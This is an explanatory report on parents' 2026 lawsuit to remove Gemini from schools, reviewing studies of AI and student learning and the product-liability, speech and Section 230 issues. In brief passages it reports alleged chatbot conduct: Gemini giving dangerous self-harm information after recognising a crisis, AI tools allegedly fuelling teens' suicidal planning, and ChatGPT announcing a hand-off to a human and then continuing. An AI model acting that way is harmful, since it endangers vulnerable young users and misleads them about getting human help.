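Students also misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. So surveys in which students say AI helps them learn are weak evidence that it does.

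The trial has limits that weaken it as evidence for the parents. Students took the exam straight after practising, so it measured what they learned from a single session, and the study doesn't show that the losses add up over a year. Funding came from research programmes at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, not from an AI company.

### What students do when they choose

Bastani and colleagues decided which students got a chatbot. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) instead searched ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, for signs that American students were using AI of their own accord. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

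The study compares two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this is harder with a problem that involves reading a graph and moving parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, they should have started to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

By autumn 2025, the time students spent on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems by 31.3% in high school, 26.9% in college and 9.0% in middle school. Fifth graders showed no detectable change. On college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

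Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether students had learned less. On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%.

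The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers had to infer it. They also measured the loss of knowledge only among people taking college placement tests, not among schoolchildren. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would affect mainly word problems, begin with ChatGPT's release and disappear under supervision.

By contrast, an experiment with American undergraduates found a benefit from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, including ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest could not. Everyone then took a test without AI. Those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations), and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard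 deviations). The college paid for the study.

So an open chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. How students used it may explain the difference. Of the Middlebury students who used AI, 61% mainly worked with it, typically by asking for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The students who had AI do the work wrote better essays with it, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the parents' account, but the evidence is weak. If about half the students were allowed AI, that 9% is around seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use it.

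The time students spend learning may matter as much. The Middlebury students had to stay in the room, and those with AI spent as long learning as those without, using the time they saved on writing to read and search. In the ALEKS records, students working unsupervised appear to use AI to finish sooner. A 14-year-old doing homework on a school Chromebook is probably more like the ALEKS students, especially if there is something more enjoyable to do afterwards.

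### Google's own trials

Google has helped to run two trials that bear directly on its claim that its AI builds understanding. Both tested AI that asks questions and gives hints, not the ordinary Gemini chatbot.

In the first, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools for seven weeks in May and June 2025 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching, and Eedi is an online maths platform. When a student got a question wrong, the platform provided either a prewritten hint or a live chat. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In others, LearnLM drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

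Chats with a human tutor or with supervised LearnLM helped students correct their mistakes much more often than hints did. To see whether the help lasted, the researchers checked how often students correctly answered the first question on the next topic. The rates were 66.2% after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over a human tutor was 5.5 points, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so it is safer to say that supervised LearnLM did about as well as a human tutor.

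The tutors found only five factual errors and nothing harmful in the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted. They sent about three-quarters with little or no change. Their most common reason for stepping in was that LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. This is a mild fault, but a frustrated student using a school laptop with no tutor watching could open another chatbot that just gives the answer.

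The second trial is closer to what American schools have, because it used the Gemini app. In late 2025, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, randomly assigned 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone (1,763 students) to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half their lessons or to carry on as normal. Teachers set the goals, wrote opening prompts and led a discussion at the end, while students worked in pairs. The Gemini classes used it for about 15 hours on average over the trial.

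Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a maths test at the end of the trial, roughly the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles. The plausible range is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. These figures adjust for students' scores before the trial, which is sensible because the Gemini classes started slightly behind. Without that adjustment, the gain was 0.216 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

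Results also varied widely around the average. Eighth-grade classes gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while seventh-grade classes ended up 0.08 behind. Only 16 seventh-grade classes took part, so their small loss may be due to chance, but they showed no sign of benefiting. Students who were already good at maths gained the most. For a student who started one standard deviation below average, the estimated gain was only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and say they want to help weaker students more.

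The trial is more credible because the researchers registered their plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the work. Google's involvement is a reason to repeat the trial independently, but several of the published results are not favorable to Gemini.

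Google describes the results less carefully in its publicity. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. That conversion uses the usual rate of progress in low- and middle-income countries, so it doesn't show how much American students would gain. Google also writes that students used the tool to build understanding in over 90% of conversations. The figure in the technical report is 91.4%, but it gives long conversations more weight, so a student who asked for one answer and left would barely affect it. One of Google's own models classified the conversations.

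Google tells educators in *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* that its studies demonstrate a "positive profound effect". The Sierra Leone result is encouraging, but "profound" is too strong for an effect that may be close to zero. A trial in science classes in India should provide more evidence. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga registered it in August 2026 as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*.

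The researchers locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning. This is the most important detail for the lawsuit because students could leave Guided Learning whenever they liked in the school version that Common Sense Media tested. A teacher can lock screens to it during a lesson, but not for homework.

### The reviews of 2026

The most useful review for American schools came out in November 2026. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, based at Stanford University, looked for studies that can show cause and effect because they assigned students at random or used a carefully chosen comparison group. They found 52, up from 20 in their previous review in March. Only five tested students' use of AI in American K-12 schools.

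The ALEKS analysis is one of the five. The other four are as follows:

| Students | AI tool | Random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,997 in grades 6–8 | A tutor added to a maths practice platform | Yes | Slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
| 2,045 in grade 6 | Coursemojo, for reading and writing lessons | No | About 8 points higher on Tennessee's state test |
| 2,771 in grade 6 | Coursemojo | No | 10.5 points higher on Texas's state test, but no clear difference on another test |
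| 58 in high school | Learn Your Way, a Google tool that adapts textbook material | Yes | Higher scores than with a digital textbook, both at once and 3 to 7 days later |

None of the five studies tested the Gemini app, the Gemini tab or AI Overview. The largest randomised trial found neither the harm the parents allege nor the benefit Google hopes for. But it tested an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations inside a maths program, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot that will write an essay.

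Walker and colleagues conclude that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce their work, though neither use has consistent effects. They also warn against assuming that a tool with "tutor" in its name is better. In one experiment, American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than when it started with encouragement and hints. In another, German students in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much from standard ChatGPT as from versions with extra prompts about motivation or study strategies. The material that teachers wrote for each problem may explain much of the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor in Turkey, and Guided Learning doesn't have such material unless a teacher supplies it.

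Some reviews report much larger benefits because they average many studies. A September 2026 analysis of AI in mathematics, listed by Stanford SCALE, puts the average benefit at 0.57 standard deviations. *Generative AI in Education*, an April 2026 conference paper that combines 53 studies, puts it at 1.186. An effect that large would move an average student to about the 88th percentile, far above any result in the large school trials.

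These averages deserve little weight in an argument about Gemini. The conference paper combines results from students at all levels of education and includes grades as well as test scores. Grades can cover work that students did with AI, and those grades reflect the AI's help as well as what the students learned.

### Children under 13

Google now offers Gemini in schools to children of every age, but most of the research is on teenagers and adults. The Turkish trial studied high school students, and the British one studied students aged 13 or older. In Sierra Leone, the researchers restricted Gemini to students aged 13 or older and left out some classes with many younger children, so that trial doesn't show whether Guided Learning works for younger children. They don't explain the age limit, which may have had more to do with consent or account rules than with learning.

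A few studies include children aged 10 to 12. The two Coursemojo studies found favourable results, but they did not randomly assign the schools or classes they compared, and Coursemojo is part of a set curriculum. The large maths trial, which starts at sixth grade, found no overall gain.

The ALEKS records go down to fifth grade, where time on word problems barely changed. This is more likely because few ten-year-olds were using AI without an adult than because AI is harmless to them. The records also end before Google put Gemini inside Classroom for all ages. If access to AI changed older students' behaviour, giving younger children the same access could change theirs too.

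There is very little evidence on children below fifth grade. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper about primary school maths, mentions one study in which pupils did better on word problems with a specially built chatbot, and warns against generalising from it. The paper also argues that young children may be worse at questioning a chatbot's answers because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. This is plausible and worth studying, but it is not a research finding.

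### Long-term habits of thought

The parents' broadest fear is that children will stop thinking for themselves. Researchers would have to follow children for years to test this properly, and generative AI has not been in schools long enough for that.

The studies people cite on this point are much narrower. In one, which Walker and colleagues summarise, 55 university students and staff wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. This suggests that they hadn't paid much attention to what they were writing, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT does lasting damage to the minds of adults or children.

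In a trial with 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. Yet the students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Teenagers who choose study methods by how helpful they feel could get into the habit of using a less effective one without noticing.

Students' habits can also improve. In the first week of the Sierra Leone trial, conversations where students mainly wanted the answer accounted for 25% of messages. That share fell to 1% by the last week of November, then rose to 6% in the final week. In Turkey, students with GPT Tutor also came to ask for help and try the problems themselves more often. The students may have learned to study better, or just that the tool they were using wouldn't give them the answer. Neither trial checked how they then used an ordinary chatbot.

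The broadest recent review, from the University of Sydney's *Australia lacks evidence on GenAI in schools, landmark global review finds* (2026), covers 271 studies of young people from age 3 to the end of school. It found growing evidence that AI can increase motivation and improve the quality of students' work, but major gaps in research on reasoning, self-regulation and long-term development. This evidence falls well short of supporting either a claim that Gemini has permanently stunted a generation or a promise from Google that it won't.

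### How much of this applies to Gemini in American schools

The ordinary Gemini chatbot most resembles GPT Base, so the Turkish trial gives good reason to worry about students who use it for maths practice. Guided Learning most resembles GPT Tutor, provided students can't switch out of it.

The closest comparison to AI Overviews in the Stanford review is a 20-minute experiment in which 91 German university students researched a scientific question. Those who used ChatGPT found the task less demanding than those who used Google search, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The participants were adults, and AI Overviews still have links beneath them, so the experiment is only weak evidence that ready-made summaries might harm students' reasoning.

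A trial that lasts a few weeks also can't show whether the effects would grow over months or years of access. The losses in Turkey could accumulate if students copied answers in every topic, since later maths builds on earlier maths. Or teachers could notice the poor exam results and change how they set work.

By mid-2025, up to 84% of American high school students were using AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. If schools removed Gemini, many of them could keep using AI through personal accounts, so the decision may make little difference to a sixteen-year-old's learning. It probably matters more for an eight-year-old who has no phone and uses AI only on a school laptop, but researchers know least about this age group.

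Some districts have the Gemini tab this year, while others have turned it off or halted students' use of generative AI. Researchers could learn more by comparing how students' scores on supervised tests change in these districts by the summer of 2027. The comparison would be rougher than a randomised trial, because the districts chose their own policies and differ in many other ways. But it would cover American children, including young ones, using the products the parents want removed.

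## The claim that Gemini is a defective product

The parents accuse Google of supplying schools with a defective product. This claim doesn't depend on whether Google forced schools to take Gemini, because a company can be liable for a dangerous product that its customers wanted. The parents have a fair chance of persuading the judge that Gemini is a product, and they can suggest safer ways to design it. They will find it harder to show that the design has injured their own children, especially if the injury they claim is that the children learned less.

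### The counts in the complaint

A complaint divides its legal claims into counts, each of which can succeed or fail separately. The parents' 146-page complaint contains ten, according to Faisal (2026), in *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*, who describes these seven:

| Count | Law it rests on | What the parents mainly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of parents' due process rights | Section 1983, a federal civil rights law | Google acted with a state's authority |
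| Defective design | State law (Faisal does not name the state) | An unreasonably dangerous design injured a child |
| Failure to warn | State law (not named) | A missing warning led to an injury |
| Negligence | State law (not named) | Google's carelessness injured a child |
| Invasion of privacy | State law (not named) | Google intruded on something private |
| Breach of the companion chatbot law | California | Gemini is a companion chatbot and Google broke the rules for them |
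| Deceptive trade practices | Texas, for Texas students only | Google misled consumers or took unfair advantage of them |

Meetali Jain's description of the suit as a civil rights case therefore refers to an actual claim, but that claim faces a serious obstacle because Google is a private company.

The United States has no general federal law of product liability, so the defect counts must rest on state law. The eight parents are suing for themselves and for 11 children in Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana. A federal judge in Texas uses Texas's rules to choose between states' laws. For personal injuries, the law of the state where the injury happened usually applies under those rules, so the judge might have to apply the product liability laws of all eight states.

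The lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's announcement that Google "knowingly marketed and distributed defective products to schools". Not every count requires them to prove that Google knew of the defects. Under strict liability, which most states apply to at least some defective products, a maker can be liable even if it was careful. Knowledge matters more for the warning count, because a company has to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about.

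The California count could help the parents because it doesn't depend on whether Gemini is a product. The state's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products* (2026) reports that the parents accuse Google of failing on both points. The law also lets an injured person ask for an injunction. But it covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and it exempts those used only for purposes such as productivity. Google would presumably call Gemini a learning tool. AI Overview fits the definition badly because it gives a summary and doesn't hold a conversation.

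### Whether software is a product

Judges developed product liability for physical things, such as cars, ladders and medicines. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American law published in 1998, defines a product as tangible property but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Software can fit that description. For example, Google supplies the same Classroom software to every school, much as a manufacturer sells the same model of laptop to many schools.

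Product liability law treats information differently. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which to eat. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It worried that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. But it suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do.

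Gemini resembles both the encyclopedia and the software because it is a program that produces text. Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot's Alleged Role in Man's Suicide* notes that courts have only recently begun to consider whether such systems fall under the rules for physical goods. The best-known ruling came in a case that also involved Google.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

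Megan Garcia sued Character AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to a Character AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia's lawyers included two of the organisations behind the Marshall suit, Tech Justice Law and Social Media Victims Law Center.

Judge Anne Conway dismissed only one claim on 21 May 2025 and let the rest of the case proceed. She accepted that the app could be a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

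Garcia accused Google of helping to develop the technology. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google, and Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google decided not to release their model after employees worried that people would read too much meaning into its words. Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew the company was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a judge can't weigh Google's evidence about any later corrections at that stage.

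Google strongly disagreed with the ruling, saying that it and Character AI were entirely separate and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. Google can't use that defence for Gemini, because it makes Gemini.

Conway's ruling gives the Marshall parents limited help. She was deciding only whether to dismiss the case, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The judge in Marshall also doesn't have to follow a Florida trial court's ruling.

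In December 2024 two families brought a similar case against Character Technologies and Google in the Marshall court. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) also asked for an injunction. The companies' settlements in 2026 included Texas cases, so this one produced no verdict to guide the parents now suing Google.

Conway's distinction would divide the complaints about Gemini. Turning on the Gemini tab by default, using the same filters for every child under 18 and sending staff few alerts are features of the software. A dangerous sentence in an AI Overview looks more like an idea or expression, as in the mushroom encyclopedia. An app that writes a student's essay on request is harder to classify, because the essay is expression but the parents object to the software writing one, whatever its content.

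### What the social media cases decided

Thousands of families and school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube over designs that they say get children hooked. Judges have disagreed about whether social media is a product:

- In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases in Los Angeles, dismissed the product liability claims because she thought the doctrine fitted social media poorly. She let the negligence claims continue.
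- In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in California, looked at each feature separately. She allowed defect claims over features such as weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, but not over the companies' recommendation algorithms.

Both judges were ruling on requests to dismiss. The first of the Los Angeles cases then went to trial, and in March 2026 a jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned YouTube 30% of the responsibility. Social Media Victims Law Center was among the firms representing her.

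In the same month, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general. That verdict rested on a consumer protection law, which the state could enforce without proving that a defective product had injured a particular child.

The Los Angeles verdict is the more relevant of the two because Google lost a case about how a design affected a child's mental health. But since Kuhl had already dismissed the product claims, the verdict supports the Marshall parents' negligence count more than their strict liability claim for defective design. The jury also heard detailed evidence about one woman's life, and its verdict doesn't bind a court in Texas.

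Gonzalez Rogers's method seems the more useful one for the claim against Gemini, because a judge could consider whether a missing parental control is a defect without deciding whether every answer Gemini gives is a product.

### Two tests for a defective design

If the judge accepts that Gemini is a product, the parents have to show that its design is unreasonably dangerous. States use two main tests for this.

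Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A driver knows that a car can crash but doesn't expect the steering wheel to come off. The other test, often called risk–utility, weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness. A court considers how likely and severe an injury would be, what a safer design would cost, and whether users could avoid the danger by being careful.

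To decide whether a product's design is defective, courts in Texas, Georgia and New York mainly weigh its risks against its utility, while Oklahoma courts look at consumer expectations. California and Pennsylvania let plaintiffs use either test, and Illinois courts can combine the two. Indiana courts ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing the product, so a design claim there is much like a negligence claim.

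Consumer expectations probably don't help the parents with ordinary mistakes, since most adults know that chatbots get facts wrong. They probably help more with the answers about self-harm that Common Sense Media got from the Gemini app, because few parents would expect an app their child uses at school to recognise a crisis and then supply dangerous information in its next answer. Those tests did not cover Gemini in Classroom, though, so the parents would need evidence that it behaves the same way.

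Google can defend AI Overview by saying that people have always known a search engine might lead to harmful pages. The parents could answer that a list of links leaves the user to choose a source, while the summary comes first and appears to be Google's own answer. A child may trust it more for that reason.

AI Overview may also be more vulnerable than the Gemini tab when a court weighs risk against utility. The tab can make practice quizzes from a teacher's own materials, and students would lose that without it. AI Overview's summary mostly saves students from opening a page, which may be what their teacher wanted them to do. However, Google could point out that the linked pages have dangers too.

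### The safer design that Texas requires

Under Texas law, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is dangerous must also prove that a safer alternative existed. The plaintiff must show that the alternative would probably have prevented the injury, or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. It must also have been technically and economically feasible when the product left the maker's control. Google changes Gemini often, so lawyers would have to establish which version a child used and what Google could have built by then.

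The parents have already suggested some alternatives. Besides the removal of Gemini, Faisal reports, they ask for 11 weaker remedies, which include a default of off, verifiable consent from parents and a switch for the AI in Search. Some of these would also work as safer designs, as would features that Google or other companies already offer in some form:

| Safer design | What it might prevent | Evidence that it is feasible | Weak point |
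|---|---|---|---|
| An off switch for AI Overview | Harmful or ready-made answers in schools that use it | Outside software already hides the summaries in Los Angeles | It protects nobody where the school leaves the AI on |
| Separate settings for each age group | Answers unsuited to younger children | Google already has filters for under-18s, and schools can sort students into groups | A filter can miss an indirect cry for help |
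| Locked Guided Learning | Copying finished work | Researchers locked students' accounts to it in Sierra Leone | The app has written essays even in this mode |
| A standard box of crisis resources | Bad advice in a crisis | Google shows one for some searches | The software still has to recognise the crisis |
| Alerts to school staff | Long crisis conversations that no adult notices | Other companies sell schools such software | Staff would see more of students' private conversations |

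The switch and the crisis box are promising for AI Overview. Neither would prevent students from using Search to find a source or check a date.

The case is weaker for Gemini in Classroom because schools can already turn the tab off. The parents would have to argue that it should have been off by default, or that schools should have been able to lock it to Guided Learning for homework as well as in class. Of these changes, the lock would most directly address their complaint about cheating. To meet the Texas test, they would also need evidence that the lock would have reduced the harm, and a version of Guided Learning that still writes essays would do little to reduce it.

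Removing Gemini altogether is unlikely to count as a safer design of Gemini, since no useful product would remain. But the parents could argue that the product is Google Search and that AI Overview is one of its parts. Search without AI Overview would then be an alternative design, like a car without a dangerous bonnet ornament. Google has said that AI is too deeply integrated into Search to separate the two. That may help it argue that an alternative isn't feasible, but it also makes it harder for Google to argue that AI Overview is a separate product.

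### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if it comes without an adequate warning. The parents would have to show that Google knew or should have known of a danger, that its warning was inadequate, and that a better one would probably have prevented the injury.

Google had specific information about the risks by 2026. Common Sense Media rated the school version of the Gemini app "High Risk" in January and sent Google a draft of its report on Search before publishing it in July. The lawyers in *Emma v. Google*, the suit over a 13-year-old girl, also cite tests by KORA, a non-profit research project. According to EdTech Law Center, Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, failed dozens of KORA's measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed only three. The centre alleges that Google's leaders knew the model was dangerous when they released it.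 The test results alone don't prove that, because they don't show what the leaders had seen before the release.

The complaint about labelling looks weaker. EconoTimes reports that the parents accuse Google of not making clear that its chatbots are artificial, yet one feature is called "AI Overview". A seven-year-old may not understand what "AI" means, but a longer label might not help either.

A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. A school wouldn't learn that the app may miss signs of psychosis from a general notice to students that Gemini can make mistakes. Google could have told administrators about this risk before it turned on the tab in August, and some would probably have turned the tab off. Parents can't change the school's settings, but if warned, they could at least talk to their children.

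### The school's part

Google says it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms", the Associated Press reports. In a product liability case, this becomes an argument that the school is responsible for what happened, because it chose to give students the AI and could have turned it off.

American courts sometimes accept arguments of this kind. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in New York. The company that owned the bus had chosen not to buy an optional alarm. The state's highest court ruled that the bus was not defective for lacking one, because the buyer knew the product well and was in a good position to judge whether it needed the alarm.

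A district that studies Gemini, gets a full account of its risks and then chooses to turn it on would be in a similar position to the bus company. Many districts were not in that position in August 2026, when Google turned on the Gemini tab and some officials learned of it from the news. The argument is weakest for AI Overview, because Google offers schools no version of Search without it. Google's plan for 2027 would strengthen its position on the Gemini tab, since every school with the tab would then have chosen to turn it on.

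*Emma* shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. EdTech Law Center says the school's monitoring software, made by another company, was badly configured and was still sending alerts to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier. That counsellor warned the girl's parents. Google could blame the school for the configuration, and the parents could reply that Google should have built alerts into its own product. A jury that awards damages can divide responsibility between Google and the school. The Marshall parents aren't asking for damages, so the judge would instead have to decide whether Google's own conduct justified an order.

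### Injury and cause

Texas law on design defect claims requires a personal injury, property damage or a death. The plaintiff must also show that the defect was a substantial cause of that harm and that the harm would not have happened without the defect.

Other suits make specific allegations about injury and cause. The parents in *Emma*, a North Carolina couple, say that their daughter was healthy until she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025, and that within months she was planning suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that their case has moved from a California state court to a federal one. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* describes another suit in federal court in California, over the suicide of an adult, Jonathan Gavalas. The suit alleges that Google designed Gemini to put users' engagement ahead of their safety.

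Plaintiffs can be specific about the defect. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege in their suit against OpenAI over his death that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human, then continued the conversation. If that is true, the design flaw and its fix are easy to identify.

Reports of the Marshall suit describe nothing comparable for the 11 children. The complaint alleges that Google's AI has encouraged children to kill themselves, but what happened to Emma did not injure a child in Indiana. In *Rivera v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2002), the appeals court whose rulings bind the Marshall court threw out a suit by patients who had taken a withdrawn painkiller without harm, holding that they had no standing to sue over a danger that had injured only other people. The parents can distinguish their case because those patients wanted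 money for pills they had already taken, while these children may use Gemini in the future. The parents will still need to describe a real and fairly immediate threat to their own children.

Many more families could claim lost learning, but courts have been reluctant to treat it as an injury. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man sued his schools because he had graduated from high school able to read only at about a fifth-grade level. A California appeals court dismissed the case because it saw no agreed standard for good teaching and too many possible reasons a student might fail to learn. New York's highest court reached a similar result in 1979.

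Because those rulings protected schools, the parents could argue that a judge who won't tell teachers how to teach can still hold Google responsible for its software. But proving what caused the poor learning is just as hard. A student's weak algebra might be due to Gemini, an absent teacher, a phone, or ChatGPT at home.

The evidence in the complaint doesn't solve this problem. EconoTimes reports that the parents cite lower maths, science and English scores in Boston, Denver and New York City after Google's AI tools arrived or Google promoted them. Scores can fall for many reasons, and the decline would be stronger evidence if it were larger than in similar districts without the tools. States usually hold their main tests in spring, so the scores are unlikely to reflect the Gemini tab, which reached students in August. The parents add that the share of students who reported using AI for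 homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December 2025. These figures seem to include every company's AI, which would make it harder to blame Google in particular.

The Turkish trial, in which students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot later scored lower on an exam, is better evidence of cause. An expert witness could use it to explain how a chatbot might harm learning. But the trial used a chatbot other than Gemini and tested students only right after each practice session, so a judge could accept its results and still find no lasting injury to any of these 11 children.

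The remedy the parents want is also a difficulty, because product liability normally compensates somebody for an injury that has already happened. The Texas statute defines a "products liability action" as one for damages. The parents might argue that they don't have to prove a safer design, since they want no damages. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because Texas judges had been moving towards requiring that proof independently of the statute. The definition may help Google more, since Google could cite it as evidence that product liability law wasn't meant for orders that take a product away from everyone.

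### Whether Gemini's answers are protected speech

Google could also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers Gemini's answers. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company said that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide. It added that users have a right to receive its chatbots' words, and that Garcia wanted a court order that would fundamentally change how they worked.

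Conway responded in her order that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that she left the question open at that stage and let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. News reports sometimes overstate her response. Courthouse News, for example, quotes the order but writes that she said large language models are not speech.

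Conway's critics think she should have gone further. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement then ended any chance of a ruling from a higher court.

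Google has a stronger precedent in Marshall than Character Technologies had in Florida. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), the appeals court that covers Texas overturned a verdict against Hustler over a 14-year-old boy who died after apparently trying a dangerous practice described in one of its articles. The court held that the Constitution protected the article because it did not incite anyone to act. If the judge treats a Gemini answer like a magazine article, the parents will find it very hard to sue over its content.

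A magazine article, however, has a human author with something to say, and it doesn't reply to a reader in distress. The parents can also avoid much of the problem by concentrating on defaults, alerts and age settings. A judge could order Google to add an off switch without objecting to anything Gemini has written. An order to remove Gemini from schools would be harder to defend on this ground, because it would take away good answers along with bad ones. Google could say that such an order interferes with students who want those answers, though students with a personal account could still get them outside school.

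### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Google when an ordinary search result leads to a harmful page. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a family blamed the social network's weak age checks after a man sexually assaulted a girl he had met through it. The appeals court that covers Texas ruled that Section 230 barred the claim. The judge in Marshall has to follow that ruling, which is less favorable to arguments about design than some decisions in California.

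But Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for information that it helped create. When the Gemini app writes an answer, it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. A student who asks for help with a worksheet contributes the prompt but doesn't write the reply.

AI Overview is a closer case, because it summarises other people's web pages. The law lists software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the services it covers, and Google could describe a summary as digested content. This argument is strongest when the summary faithfully repeats a page, and weak when the AI misstates its sources or combines several pages into advice found in none of them. The parents could also say that they object to the lack of an off switch, which isn't content from an outside website.

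Google can raise both defences, but they are in tension. Calling Gemini's answers its own speech would help Google's First Amendment defence, but to use Section 230 it has to argue that they came from somebody else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. The ruling doesn't bind the judge in Marshall, but the parents' lawyers will probably cite it if Google claims that Gemini's answers are its own speech.

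## The claim that Google uses its market power to force AI on schools

The parents' lawyers allege that Google used its "monopoly position in the education space" to coerce schools into taking its AI. Google does dominate school software, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally protected a monopoly in internet search. But school software and search are different markets, and neither fact proves that Google has broken antitrust law in its dealings with schools. An antitrust claim would also be harder to make because antitrust law protects competition between companies, and many of the objecting schools want a search engine without AI rather than one with a competitor's AI.

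### Whether the parents are making an antitrust claim

The parents probably aren't suing Google under antitrust law. The complaint has ten counts, and none of the seven that Faisal describes is an antitrust claim. Tech Justice Law mentions "antitrust violations" in its announcement only to explain why schools find Google Search so hard to replace. The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal doesn't mention an antitrust count either. One of the other three counts could be an antitrust claim, but the lawyers would have had good reason to publicise it.

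The parents borrow the language of antitrust. They accuse Google of treating young Americans as "another market to corner", according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents in Eight States Sue Google in Texas Federal Court* (2026), which took the quotation from the Guardian.

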